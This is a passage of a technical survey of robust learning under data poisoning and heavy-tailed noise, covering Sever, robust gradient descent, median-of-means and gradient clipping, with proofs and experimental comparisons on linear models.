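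When the attack targeted the other methods, Sever had clearly lower error than they did once contamination reached about 1.5% on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. At 10% contamination on the drug data, its mean squared test error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 for a model trained without added outliers. Sever's advantage was modest, since its error exceeded that of the model trained without added outliers by 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defense because they deleted mainly good data, which raised the outliers' share. In histograms, the outliers' losses and input distances were well inside the clean range, but their Sever scores stood out in the tail. This is because the outliers have almost the same input, so their gradients line up.

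Sever's error on the drug data stayed fairly small even when the experimenters tuned α and β to maximize it. At low contamination, every method had lower error than the model trained on the original data, apparently because that data already contained a few natural outliers.

### Support vector machines and spam

A linear support vector machine predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which is zero for any example classified correctly by a large enough margin. The experimenters took their poisoning method from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), where it was designed to get past filters that delete anomalous training points. With 1% poison, it had raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 13% even against the best filter that Koh and colleagues tried. Steinhardt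 worked on both projects, but the attack was not designed to beat Sever.

On synthetic data with 500 features, a model trained on clean data misclassified 5.8% of test examples. The experimenters generated 56 attacks at each contamination level from 0.5% to 3%. At 1.5% contamination, the worst attack raised the error of the filter that removes high-loss points above 30%. Sever's error never exceeded 9.05%.

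The spam test used emails from the Enron corporation, with 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing. Each email had 5,116 features, more than the number of training examples, so the training set was far smaller than the theory requires. The filters ran for two rounds and treated spam and legitimate mail separately. Because one class was much smaller than the other, they removed a larger share of the data than the contamination fraction. If the smaller class holds a quarter of the data and an attacker adds outliers equal to 1% of all examples to it, the outliers make up 4% of that class, so the filter must remove 2% of each class in each of the two rounds.

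The experimenters tried 96 settings of the attack. No setting defeated all the alternative defenses, but each alternative did badly under some setting. Since a defender cannot choose the attack, the fair comparison is between worst cases. At 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while the alternatives' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. The clean model's error was 3%, so the poison still more than doubled the error even with Sever.

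### Outliers that stay hidden until others are gone

At 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the error was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks and much higher in the other six. In those six, some outliers received enormous scores in the first round, but others had a gradient of exactly zero.

The hinge loss can hide an outlier from the filter until the other outliers are gone. Suppose that an outlier has the false label −1 and that the poisoned model gives w·x = −2. The model's prediction matches the false label, so the loss is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 and the gradient is also zero. The filter therefore does not detect the outlier. Once the filter has deleted the other outliers, the refitted model moves back towards the clean solution and may give w·x = 3. The loss is then 4, the gradient is the full input x, and the outlier pulls the model back towards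 the false label. The outlier now has a high score, but a filter that has used up its rounds will not compute it.

A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six attacks. The experimenters also lowered p, so three rounds removed about as much data as two had. The improvement therefore came from checking for outliers again after refitting. They added the third round after seeing the failure with two and tested it on the same six attacks, so the results don't show how many rounds a different attack would require.

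The version with the stopping test has no such preset limit. It checks the gradients after every refit and continues as long as their variance is too high. An outlier whose gradient is still zero when the algorithm stops does not affect the final parameters.

### Later tests on linear models

Later tests of Sever on linear models gave mixed results, and two of them came from a group that includes Gautam Kamath, one of Sever's inventors. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) introduced an attack and tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against models that included logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Removing the 3% of points with the highest Sever scores greatly weakened the attack. But with 3% poison, the attack had lowered the accuracy of the undefended logistic regression by only 2.79 percentage points.

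Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) then built a much stronger attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Like the ridge attack, it makes the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones at parameters the attacker chooses. Logistic regression classifies 92.35% of the MNIST test digits correctly after clean training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost under this attack. In the "clipped" columns, the attacker kept the poisoned inputs within the range of the clean data.

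| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | No defense | Sever | Clipped, no defense | Clipped, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| 10 | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |

Sever helped in every case, but at 10% contamination it recovered only about 4 of the 64 percentage points of accuracy lost. The filter removed about as many data points as the attacker had added, but it must have missed many of the poisoned ones, because accuracy would otherwise have returned to nearly 92%. The result does not contradict the theorem, which is proved only for contamination up to about 3%. The test also does not show Sever at its best, since Lu and colleagues describe removing the top-scoring points but do not mention repeated rounds.

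Wide variation in the clean gradients may also have contributed. Diakonikolas and colleagues had already warned that Sever works best when the top singular value of the clean gradients is small, whereas real data often vary strongly in a few directions. Outliers can lie along such a direction without scoring higher than the rest.

*Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022), by a group with no stake in Sever, compared it with other methods for linear regression. The group's own method, which fits the model with weights that reduce the influence of poorly fitting points, was more robust than its competitors under many kinds of simulated corruption. The group did have a stake in that result, since it was testing its own method.

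## Robust gradient descent for convex losses

Sever trains first and filters afterwards. The other approach is to estimate the gradient robustly at every step. No estimator recovers the gradient of the population risk exactly from poisoned data, so each step introduces a new error. If the loss is strongly convex, these errors do not accumulate, because each step also shrinks the effect of earlier errors.

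### Why gradient errors do not accumulate

Prasad and colleagues call a procedure g a gradient estimator if, at any fixed w, with high probability,

‖g(w) − ∇R(w)‖ ≤ α‖w − w*‖ + β.

Here β is the error that remains at the best parameters w*, and α is the rate at which the error grows with the distance from w*. The α term is necessary because, for many losses, the clean gradients vary more as w moves away from w*. If their standard deviation is at most σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖, an estimator whose error is √ε times the standard deviation has α = σ₁√ε and β = σ₀√ε. α can be zero, as for the loss ½‖w − z‖², whose minimizer is the mean of the data, because its gradient w − z has the same variance at every w.

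Let τₗ and τᵤ be the strong-convexity and smoothness parameters of R (written ξ and β in the previous section). The learner runs projected gradient descent with g(w) in place of the gradient and a step size of η = 2/(τₗ + τᵤ). The proof compares this step with an exact gradient step from w*, which ends at w* again. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so if e is the estimator's error,

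‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖ ≤ ‖Δ − ηG‖ + η‖e‖,

where Δ = wₜ − w* and G = ∇R(wₜ) − ∇R(w*).

The term ‖Δ − ηG‖ is the distance that would remain after an exact step. Its square is ‖Δ‖² − 2η G·Δ + η²‖G‖². For any strongly convex and smooth function,

G·Δ ≥ (τₗτᵤ‖Δ‖² + ‖G‖²)/(τₗ + τᵤ).

With the chosen step size the terms in ‖G‖² cancel, and the exact step multiplies the distance by at most (τᵤ − τₗ)/(τᵤ + τₗ). Adding the estimator's error gives

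‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖ ≤ q‖wₜ − w*‖ + ηβ, with q = (τᵤ − τₗ + 2α)/(τᵤ + τₗ).

The factor q is below 1 exactly when α < τₗ. After t steps, the distance is at most qᵗ times the starting distance plus ηβ/(1 − q). Since 1 − q = η(τₗ − α), the last term equals β/(τₗ − α). (The printed theorem omits the η and gives β/(1 − q), which is too small when η exceeds 1. The proof in the appendix has the correct term.)

At distance r from w*, the true gradient has length at least τₗr, while the error is at most αr + β. These bounds guarantee that the true gradient is larger than the error only when r is greater than β/(τₗ − α), which explains the limit.

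With τₗ = 1, τᵤ = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the step size is 0.5, the factor q is (3 − 1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.6, and the final error is at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If the starting distance is 10, the bound is 6.05 after one step and 0.19 after ten. These values of α and β correspond to ε = 1%, σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 2 in the formula above. The table shows the effect of changing only the contamination.

| ε | α | β | Factor q | Final error |
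|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 9% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 16% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no bound |

At 25%, α reaches τₗ and the guarantee no longer holds. A better proof could not avoid this, because an estimator that always returns zero has α = 1 and β = 0 for the risk ½(w − w*)², and gradient descent using it never leaves its starting point.

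An adversary can sometimes keep gradient descent from leaving its starting point. Prasad and colleagues consider linear regression with standard Gaussian inputs and noise, where the true gradient is w − w*. By a known lower bound, every gradient estimator can be off by order ε√(1 + 2‖w − w*‖²). If this error exceeds the length of the true gradient at the starting point, an adversary can force the estimate to zero, and the descent stays there. When ε is below a fixed constant, this can happen only if the starting point is within a distance of order ε of w*, where it does little harm.

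### Estimating the gradient by halving the space

For Huber contamination, Prasad and colleagues adapted a mean estimator that Lai, Rao and Vempala published in 2016. The estimator takes one d-dimensional gradient per example and works recursively.

1. Truncate the gradients. In one dimension, keep the shortest interval that contains slightly less than a share (1 − ε)² of them. In more dimensions, apply the one-dimensional method to each coordinate to find a center, then keep the smallest ball around that center that contains about the same share.
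2. Compute the covariance of the remaining gradients. Let V be the space spanned by the d/2 principal components with the greatest variance, and W the space spanned by the others.
3. In W, take the ordinary average.
4. In V, project the gradients and start again from step 1. When one dimension is left, truncate and average.

The ordinary average is reliable in W because truncation limits the total variance that outliers can add. If the clean gradients have bounded fourth moments and variance at most σ² in every direction, the squared radius of the ball is of order dσ²/√ε. A fraction ε of outliers inside this ball adds at most about dσ²√ε of variance, summed over all d directions, so the outliers can add more than 2σ²√ε in at most half of the directions. In W, the variance of the clean gradients and outliers together is therefore barely above the clean level, and the link between variance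 and shift limits the shift of the mean to order σ√ε.

The recursion has about log₂ d levels. Their errors are perpendicular, so the squares add up and the total error is of order σ√(ε log d). The spectral filter avoids the √(log d) factor. This factor grows slowly, since squaring the number of parameters raises it by only 41%. The contraction proof uses only α and β, so a better mean estimator could replace this one without changing the proof.

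### Fresh data at each step and an unknown ε

The estimator's guarantee holds at parameters that do not depend on the data. During training, however, w₂ depends on the examples used in the first step. If the learner reuses those examples to estimate the next gradient, the estimator's error and the parameters may be related in a way the guarantee does not cover.

Prasad and colleagues avoid this by sample splitting, which divides the n examples into T batches and uses each batch for only one step. If each estimate fails with probability at most δ/T, all T succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example with q = 0.6, nine steps are enough to bring the first part of the bound, 10 × 0.6ᵗ, below the final error of 0.125. With 90,000 examples, each step would use 10,000. Prasad and colleagues consider splitting a convenience for the proof and think a more complex argument could probably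 remove it.

Splitting the data into batches works under Huber contamination, where the outliers in one batch are independent of those in the others. It does not solve the problem under strong contamination, where the adversary inspects all the data before placing any outliers, so a new batch may still depend on the earlier ones.

The estimator also needs the value of ε. Normally a learner would try several values and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data, but the held-out data contain outliers too. A robust average of the held-out loss would not help, because it requires ε as well. Prasad and colleagues instead run a tournament between the models that different settings produce. It applies to models that assign a probability density to the data. For each pair of models j and k, the learner

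- finds the set A of data points to which model j assigns a higher density than model k,
- computes the share of held-out points that fall in A, and
- declares the model whose own probability for A is closer to this share the winner.

The model that loses the fewest comparisons wins the tournament. Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, 10% of the held-out points are outliers at 1,000, and the candidates have means 0 and 2. The average of all points is about 100, so the average squared loss is lower for the wrong candidate, 2. The tournament instead compares the candidates on the set A of points below 1. A has probability 0.84 under the correct model and 0.16 under the wrong one. The observed share of points in A is 0.76, which is closer to 0.84, so the correct model wins. An outlier counts as only one point inside or outside A, however extreme it is.

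The tournament finds a model whose distribution is close to the true one. This implies accurate parameters only if different parameters produce clearly different distributions.

### Tests on synthetic data and faces

The linear regression test used ε = 0.1 and noise with variance 0.1. The clean inputs were standard Gaussian, and every entry of w* was 1. The outliers had outputs of 0 and inputs with a standard deviation of d, the number of parameters, in each coordinate. The test used 10d/ε² examples, or 100,000 for d = 100.

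With 100 parameters, these outliers make least squares return nearly the zero vector, although w* has length 10. The average squared input in each coordinate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 100² ≈ 1,001, almost all of it from outliers whose output is 0, so the estimate is about 0.0009w*.

The competitors were least squares, regression with the Huber loss (which grows only linearly for large errors), RANSAC, TORRENT and a plug-in estimator. TORRENT alternates between fitting the model and keeping the fraction 1 − ε of examples that fit best. All five did badly as the dimension grew, while the error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1. The error of robust gradient descent grew linearly with ε. As in the table above, higher contamination slowed convergence until, at a high enough level, the parameters stayed at their starting point. Choosing ε by tournament worked about as well as knowing it.

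Robust gradient descent avoids the plug-in estimator's failure by taking repeated steps. For least squares, the plug-in method robustly estimates the averages of xxᵀ and yx, which are all that least squares needs. With standard Gaussian inputs and unit noise, only the average of yx is unknown. Its robust estimate is the same as one robust gradient step of size 1 from w = 0, where the gradient of an example is −yx. The variance of yx can be as large as 1 + 2‖w*‖², so if w* has length 10, the largest standard deviation is about 14 times what it would be for gradients at w*. Robust gradient descent takes further steps, and as w approaches w*, the clean gradients vary less and the estimates improve.

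The outliers in this test were easy to spot, though. With 100 parameters, a clean input has a length of about 10 and an outlier's input has a length of about 1,000. Deleting the longest inputs would have removed nearly all the outliers, but none of the competing methods simply did that.

In the classification test, the clean label was the sign of w*·x. For the outliers, the experimenters flipped the labels of one class and greatly increased the variance of its inputs. As the dimension grew, ordinary logistic regression got nearly every test label wrong, and a linear support vector machine got about half of them wrong. The robust method's error grew only gradually, in proportion to ε. Neither competitor had a defense against outliers, so the test does not compare the robust method with other defenses.

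In a test on less artificial data, the experimenters covered parts of face photographs with ten randomly placed blocks of 30 × 30 pixels, up to 28% of a 192 × 168 image. They then reconstructed each face as a weighted sum of 20 basis images ("eigenfaces"). Each pixel was one example, so the blocks corrupted only the outputs. The root-mean-square error against the original image was 0.09 for robust gradient descent, 0.13 for SCRRR (a robust regression method designed for this task), 0.175 for TORRENT and 0.21 for least squares. The best possible reconstruction from the 20 basis images had an error of 0.05. TORRENT did poorly even though it has strong guarantees when only outputs are corrupt. On some images, every method failed.

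### Robust regression, but not at the best rate

In the regression test, the error of about 0.1 at ε = 0.1 is what an optimal method would achieve. With unlimited data, Prasad and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(ε log d), while the known lower bound is of order ε, and they acknowledge that their method is not optimal in theory. The method did better in the test than the proven bound because the outliers were fixed and not adapted to the estimator.

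Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) note in an appendix title of *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* that robust gradient estimation implies robust regression, but "not necessarily optimally". The implication holds because, under strong convexity, parameters with a small gradient lie close to w*.

The rate is worse because a general gradient estimator that assumes only a covariance bound cannot avoid an error of order σ√ε. Regression data often have more structure. With Gaussian inputs and noise, for instance, very large gradients are rare, and a method designed for regression can use this. At ε = 1%, √ε is ten times ε, and a high condition number of the inputs worsens the rate further.

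### The cost compared with filtering after training

Filtering after training, as Sever does, saves little computation on a well-conditioned problem. The example with q = 0.6 takes nine steps, while Sever's regression tests used four rounds, each of which also requires fitting the model. But the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number. With a condition number of 100 and a negligible α, q is 99/101, and the same 80-fold reduction in distance takes about 220 steps. Sample splitting would then leave each step with less than 0.5% of the data.

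Each use of the estimator of Lai and colleagues also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a full covariance matrix and half of its principal components. For 100,000 examples and 100 parameters, averaging the gradients takes about 10 million additions, while computing the covariance takes about a billion multiplications. With a million parameters, the covariance matrix would have 10¹² entries. The spectral filter needs only the direction of greatest variance, which a learner can find in a few passes over the gradients without forming the matrix. Using the filter at every step would avoid this part of the computation.

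### Losses that are convex but not strongly convex

Without strong convexity, many parameters may minimize the risk, so the excess risk R(w) − R(w*) is a more natural measure of error than the distance to one particular minimizer w*. In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) determine the best achievable excess risk under strong contamination. They assume that the allowed parameters form a convex set of diameter D, that R is convex and smooth, and that the covariance bound σ² holds at every allowed w.

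Suppose that the gradient estimate is within b of the true gradient at every step and that the step size is 1/τᵤ. Convexity and smoothness then give

R(wₜ₊₁) − R(w*) ≤ (τᵤ/2)(‖wₜ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖²) + bD.

Averaging over T steps cancels all the squared distances except the first and last, which leaves a bound of τᵤD²/(2T) + bD. By convexity, this also bounds the excess risk of the average of w₁, …, w_T. With τᵤ = 3, D = 20 and b = 0.1, the bound is 600/T + 2, so the first term takes 300 steps to become as small as the second. More steps do not reduce the second term, because where the loss is flat, no curvature pulls the parameters back after an error.

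With b of order σ√ε, the excess risk is of order Dσ√ε. Such a b is hard to guarantee at every w the descent visits, because the adversary has seen the data and the parameters depend on them. Gao and colleagues solve this by fixing a fine grid of parameter values in advance. At each step, the learner estimates the gradient at the grid point nearest to w and uses it for the step from w. The grid is fine enough that smoothness limits the extra error to σ√ε. It has exponentially many points, but the learner never stores them, because it can find the nearest one by rounding each coordinate of w. The guarantee has to hold at all grid points at once. The logarithm of their number is about d, so this adds an error of order σ√(d/n), which is the usual error of estimating a d-dimensional mean from n examples.

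The resulting excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n),

and contamination dominates once n exceeds about d/ε. Sever's guarantee for convex losses has the same contamination term, but its proof needs far more data. Gao and colleagues also found an error in that proof, and correcting it adds a second term to the sample size given in the previous section. With L again limiting how far a clean gradient may lie from the population gradient, the corrected number is

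dL²/(σ²ε) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

The extra term arises because squared projections can be as large as L², so their average takes many examples to settle near σ². In the earlier case of 100 parameters and 1% contamination, the extra term adds a million examples to the 10,000 from d/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. If L is infinite, as for squared loss with Gaussian inputs, Sever's general bound gives no guarantee. The grid method needs only a smooth population risk. Gao and colleagues show that plain robust gradient descent, without a grid, reaches the same rate if the individual losses are also well-behaved.

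No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. To see this for the contamination term, take the loss −w·x with w between −10 and 10. Suppose that x is 0 with probability 99% and otherwise takes a fixed value, which is either +10 or −10. The best parameter is w = 10 in the first case and w = −10 in the second, with a risk of −1 in both. An adversary who reverses the sign of half the nonzero values makes the two cases look the same. Any w ≤ 0 has an excess risk of at least 1 in the first case, and any w ≥ 0 has an excess risk of at least 1 in the second. With D = 20, σ ≈ 1 and ε = 1%, this lower bound is half of Dσ√ε.

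The proof published by Gao and colleagues compares a case where the rare value is positive with one where it is equally likely to be positive or negative. This fails because every w has the same risk in the second case, so a learner who always answers w = 10 is right in both. Comparing the positive rare value with its negative mirror image repairs the argument, so the conclusion stands.

They also extend the method to risks with kinks, where the gradient changes abruptly. The learner evaluates each example's loss at slightly shifted parameters, with a different random shift for each example, which smooths the risk on average. The contamination term becomes (σ + L̄)D√ε, where L̄ is the greatest slope of the population risk. Their filter stops after removing a set share of the data, so it needs the value of ε but not σ. A preliminary run of the filter estimates σ well enough to set the grid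 spacing. The work is theoretical and leaves open how the method performs on real data.

### Acceleration

If each step uses its own batch of data, a method that needs fewer steps has more examples for each gradient estimate, so faster optimization could improve accuracy as well as save time. In *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, Marchis and Loh (2025) study this possibility for Nesterov's momentum, which adds part of the previous move to each step. For smooth and strongly convex risks, they find that momentum reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor, because plain gradient descent already converges geometrically. Prasad and colleagues had suspected that a method's stability matters more than its speed when gradients are inexact.

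Acceleration helps more with the Frank–Wolfe method, which at each step moves part of the way towards the allowed point that minimizes the linear approximation of the risk. For linear regression with heavy-tailed noise and a fixed number of parameters, Marchis and Loh show that the ordinary version reaches an error of order n^(−1/6) in about n^(1/3) steps. Their accelerated version reaches n^(−1/5) in about n^(1/5) steps, up to a logarithm. With a million examples, these errors are about 0.1 and 0.06 before constants. Robust gradient descent does much better than either version on the same problem, with an error of order √(d/n), or 0.001 times √d. The accelerated version also requires that the gradient stay away from zero on the allowed set, so the set must exclude the best parameters and grow towards them as data accumulate.

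These gains come from reducing random error. Planted outliers add an error term of order σ√ε, which stays the same because a larger batch contains the same share of outliers.

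## Heavy-tailed noise compared with deliberate corruption

Heavy-tailed gradients can produce outliers even in clean data. A sample occasionally contains a very large gradient, which distorts the average just as a planted outlier would. Prasad and colleagues use the same robust gradient descent for both problems, with a different gradient estimator for each, because more data can overcome heavy-tailed noise but not the corruption of a fixed fraction of samples.

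### Why rare gradients matter less as data grow

Suppose a model has one parameter, and its clean gradient is 0 except once in a million examples, when it is +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1. About 1% of samples of 10,000 examples contain one of these rare gradients, which moves the average by 0.1, ten times the standard error of 0.01. In a sample of a million, one rare gradient moves the average by only 0.001. An adversary who controls 1% of the examples can move the average by about 0.1 at either sample size, because the number of outliers grows with the data and they all have the same sign.

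With heavy tails, the danger is an unlucky sample. Let δ be the probability of failure that the learner accepts. If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ² in each of d directions, the average of n gradients can be off by order σ√(d/(nδ)) with probability δ. For Gaussian gradients, the error is only of order σ√(d/n) + σ√(log(1/δ)/n). *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) shows that least squares has the same weakness when the noise in the outputs is heavy-tailed.

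Unlucky samples are a bigger problem in gradient descent because it divides the accepted risk among its steps. If the total risk is 1% over 100 steps, δ is 0.0001 at each step, and the factor 1/√δ is 100.

### Averaging in blocks

For heavy tails, Prasad and colleagues use Stanislav Minsker's geometric median-of-means. Like the 2017 method for distributed training, it averages the gradients in groups and takes the geometric median of the averages. The groups are 1 + ⌊3.5 log(1/δ)⌋ equal blocks of examples.

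A rare huge gradient spoils only the average of the block that contains it. In one dimension, a block average lies more than two of its standard deviations from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. With 17 blocks, the median of the block averages is that far off only if at least nine of them are, which happens with probability at most about 1.2%. This probability falls exponentially with the number of blocks, so to keep it below δ, the number of blocks only has to grow with log(1/δ).

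In any dimension, the estimate is within

11 √(tr(Σ) log(1.4/δ)/n)

of the true gradient with probability at least 1 − δ. Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances in all directions, which is at most dσ². At δ = 0.0001, the bound is 34 √(tr(Σ)/n), compared with 100 √(tr(Σ)/n) for the plain average. At δ = 0.01, the figures are 24 and 10, so the plain average has the better guarantee. Median-of-means gains the advantage only when δ is below about 0.001, as it is when the learner divides a small risk among many steps.

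Prasad and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 128 parameters, Gaussian inputs and noise from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. It had a lower error than least squares, ridge regression, the LASSO and two earlier robust methods, even with 12 examples per parameter. Its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter. Tuning was also easier than with poisoned held-out data, which had required a tournament to choose settings. Here, choosing them by the plain average of the held-out loss worked about as well as using a median-of-means.

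### How 1% poison spoils most blocks

The number of blocks depends on δ but not on the contamination fraction ε, so the method fails under poisoning. For δ = 0.01, 3.5 log(100) is 16.1, which gives 17 blocks. With 1,700 gradients, each block holds 100. If 1% of the gradients are outliers, a block contains none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so on average about 11 of the 17 blocks contain at least one. The probability that a majority of the blocks contain an outlier is about 87%.

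An outlier at a distance of a million moves its block average by 10,000. If the adversary puts all outliers at the same point, the corrupted averages all shift far in the same direction. Once most of the block averages are corrupted, their geometric median is far off too.

With a fixed number of blocks, median-of-means becomes more vulnerable to corruption as the number of gradients grows. If 17,000 gradients are split into 17 blocks of 1,000 and 1% of gradients are corrupted, a block has a probability of only 0.00004 of containing no corrupted gradients. Prasad and colleagues therefore use the estimator of Lai, Rao and Vempala under Huber contamination, whose error stays of order σ√(ε log d) as n grows. Marchis and Loh also treat the two cases separately, using median-of-means for heavy tails and covering Huber contamination in an appendix.

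### What clipping costs

Gradient clipping is a cheaper way to limit both kinds of outlier. It shortens every gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ and keeps its direction:

clip(g, λ) = g · min(1, λ/‖g‖).

The learner must clip each example's gradient separately. Clipping only the batch average limits the length of the step, but one huge outlier in the batch still determines the step's direction.

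The choice of λ is a trade-off. Suppose that training has come close to the best parameters, so the clean gradients have a mean near zero. After clipping, each poisoned gradient has length at most λ, so together they shift the average by at most about ελ. A low threshold keeps this cost small but also shortens clean gradients, which shifts the average if the long ones lean to one side. Along a unit vector u, clipping changes a gradient g by at most |u·g|, and only if g is longer than λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average change is at most

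√E[(u·g)²] · √P(‖g‖ > λ) ≤ σ · σ√d/λ.

The bound on the probability holds because the squared length of a clean gradient averages at most dσ². The total cost is therefore at most about ελ + σ²√d/λ. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = σd^(1/4)/√ε, where it is

2σ√ε · d^(1/4).

With 100 parameters, σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the best clipping threshold is about 32 and the bound on clipping's error is 0.63. At 625 parameters, the bound reaches σ = 1. If the true gradient is shorter than σ, always estimating zero would also meet this bound. The spectral filter's error is of order σ√ε in any dimension.

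Some clean distributions nearly reach the bound. In the case with 100 parameters, suppose that 2.5% of the clean gradients have length 63 and a component of 6.3 along u, and that the others balance them so that the mean is zero. Clipping at 32 halves the long gradients and shifts the average by about 0.08, a quarter of what the bound allows. Clipping shifts the average less when the tails are lighter. If nearly all clean gradients have a length between 8 and 12, a threshold of 12 doesn't change them, and the poison shifts the average by at most 0.12. The shift from the poison still grows like εσ√d, as it does for a limit on gradient length.

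### Clipped descent under both disturbances

A clipping threshold suited to heavy-tailed noise alone is dangerous under poisoning. *Heavy-tailed Streaming Statistical Estimation* (Tsai, Prasad et al., 2022) analyzes stochastic gradient descent that clips the gradient of one new example at each step. For strongly convex risks, the threshold grows with the square root of the number of examples N, so the bias from clipping clean gradients falls like 1/√N, the same rate as the random error.

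Under poisoning, the error term ελ grows with the threshold λ. For a one-dimensional mean with variance 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula sets the threshold at about 45 for 10,000 examples and 435 for a million, assuming a good starting point. If 1% of the examples are poisoned (ε = 0.01), the estimate can then be off by about 0.45 in the smaller sample and 4.3 in the larger one.

Theorists have studied clipping mainly as a remedy for heavy-tailed noise. *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (2026) explains that under such noise, the error of plain stochastic gradient descent must grow as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability, and that the method may not converge even on average if the variance is infinite. According to the history in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026), Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that clipped descent converges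 on average, and Nguyen and colleagues proved in 2023 that it also converges with high probability, without added momentum or normalization.

Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, add an adversary. At each of T steps, the adversary sees the new gradient and everything before it, and may replace up to q gradients in total. The loss is convex and smooth with parameter L, the starting point lies within R of a minimizer, and the step size falls linearly. Let s² bound the expected squared length of the noise in a clean gradient. The threshold is

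λ = max{4LR, s√(T/(log(8/δ) + q))}.

The value 4LR keeps the true gradient from being clipped early in training, when it is long. Without poison, the second value grows like √T, much as in the work of Tsai and colleagues. If the adversary replaces a share ε of the gradients, so that q = εT, the second value never exceeds s/√ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk at the final parameters is then of order

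LR²(log(1/δ)/T + ε) + sR√(log(1/δ)/T + ε).

As T grows, the heavy-tail terms vanish and the terms in ε remain.

The guarantee is weak in practice because the bound can grow with the dimension and has large constants. The quantity s measures the whole noise vector, so it equals σ√d when the noise has variance σ² in each of d directions, and the last term then includes a factor √d. The matching lower bound uses a one-parameter problem, so it does not show whether a dimension factor is necessary. The first term has a factor of 1,024, while the excess risk at the starting point is at most LR²/2. The bound therefore improves on not training only if the adversary replaces fewer than about one gradient in 2,000.

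Jiang and colleagues also cover noise with infinite variance but a finite moment of some order a between 1 and 2. The poison's contribution then scales with the poisoned fraction to the power 1 − 1/a instead of its square root. At a = 1.5, 1% poison contributes 0.01^(1/3) ≈ 0.22 instead of 0.1, in units of sR. Their lower bound shows that no method can improve this power. Heavier tails increase the damage a fixed amount of poison can do, because large planted gradients are harder to distinguish from clean ones.

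### Counting rare gradients as outliers

The sum log(1/δ)/T + ε also appears in the theory of the spectral filter. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, prove that the filter's error is, up to a logarithm in the first term, of order

√(tr(Σ)/n) + σ√ε + σ√(log(1/δ)/n).

In their proof, heavy tails act like an additional share of outliers of order log(1/δ)/n, where δ is the failure probability and n is the sample size. If δ is one in a million, log(1/δ) is about 14, so, ignoring constants, the tails count as about 14 outliers whether the sample has 10,000 examples or a million. Poisoning 1% of the examples creates 100 outliers in the smaller sample and 10,000 in the larger one.

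A defense against corruption can bias the mean estimate when the gradients are heavy-tailed but clean. In a large clean sample, the variance is at most about σ² in every direction, so a filter with a stopping test deletes nothing. The simple version of Sever, however, always deletes a preset share of the data. If it deletes the 1% of clean gradients that lie farthest out on one side, it can shift the mean by 0.1σ, however large the sample.

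Median-of-means can withstand deliberate corruption if the number of blocks grows in proportion to εn + log(1/δ), so that outliers reach only a minority of them. With 1,700 gradients, 1% of them poisoned, blocks of ten give 170 averages, of which at most 17 contain an outlier. Running the spectral filter on these averages, instead of taking their geometric median, removes the dimension factor from the error due to poison and the extra logarithm from the first term. But the error due to poison remains of order σ√ε even for Gaussian gradients, while a filter on the individual gradients can reach order ε√log(1/ε) if their covariance is known.

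### One algorithm for two problems

*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) explains why the filter works for both heavy-tailed noise and deliberate corruption. It defines a task called spectral sample reweighing, which is close to the weighting problem of Zhu and colleagues. The learner must find weights and a center ν for which the largest weighted variance around ν is within a constant factor of the smallest possible value. For poisoned data, the learner solves this task directly on the gradients, and the link between variance and shift puts ν within order σ√ε of the true mean.

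For heavy-tailed data, the learner solves the task on block averages. The proof uses Lugosi and Mendelson's result that, with probability 1 − δ, in every direction 99% of the block averages are close to the true mean. If in every direction most block averages are also close to a point ν, then at least one is close to both ν and the true mean along the line between them, so ν is close to the true mean. Checking every direction would seem to take exponential time, so Hopkins and colleagues show that a small weighted variance around ν is an equivalent condition, up to constants.

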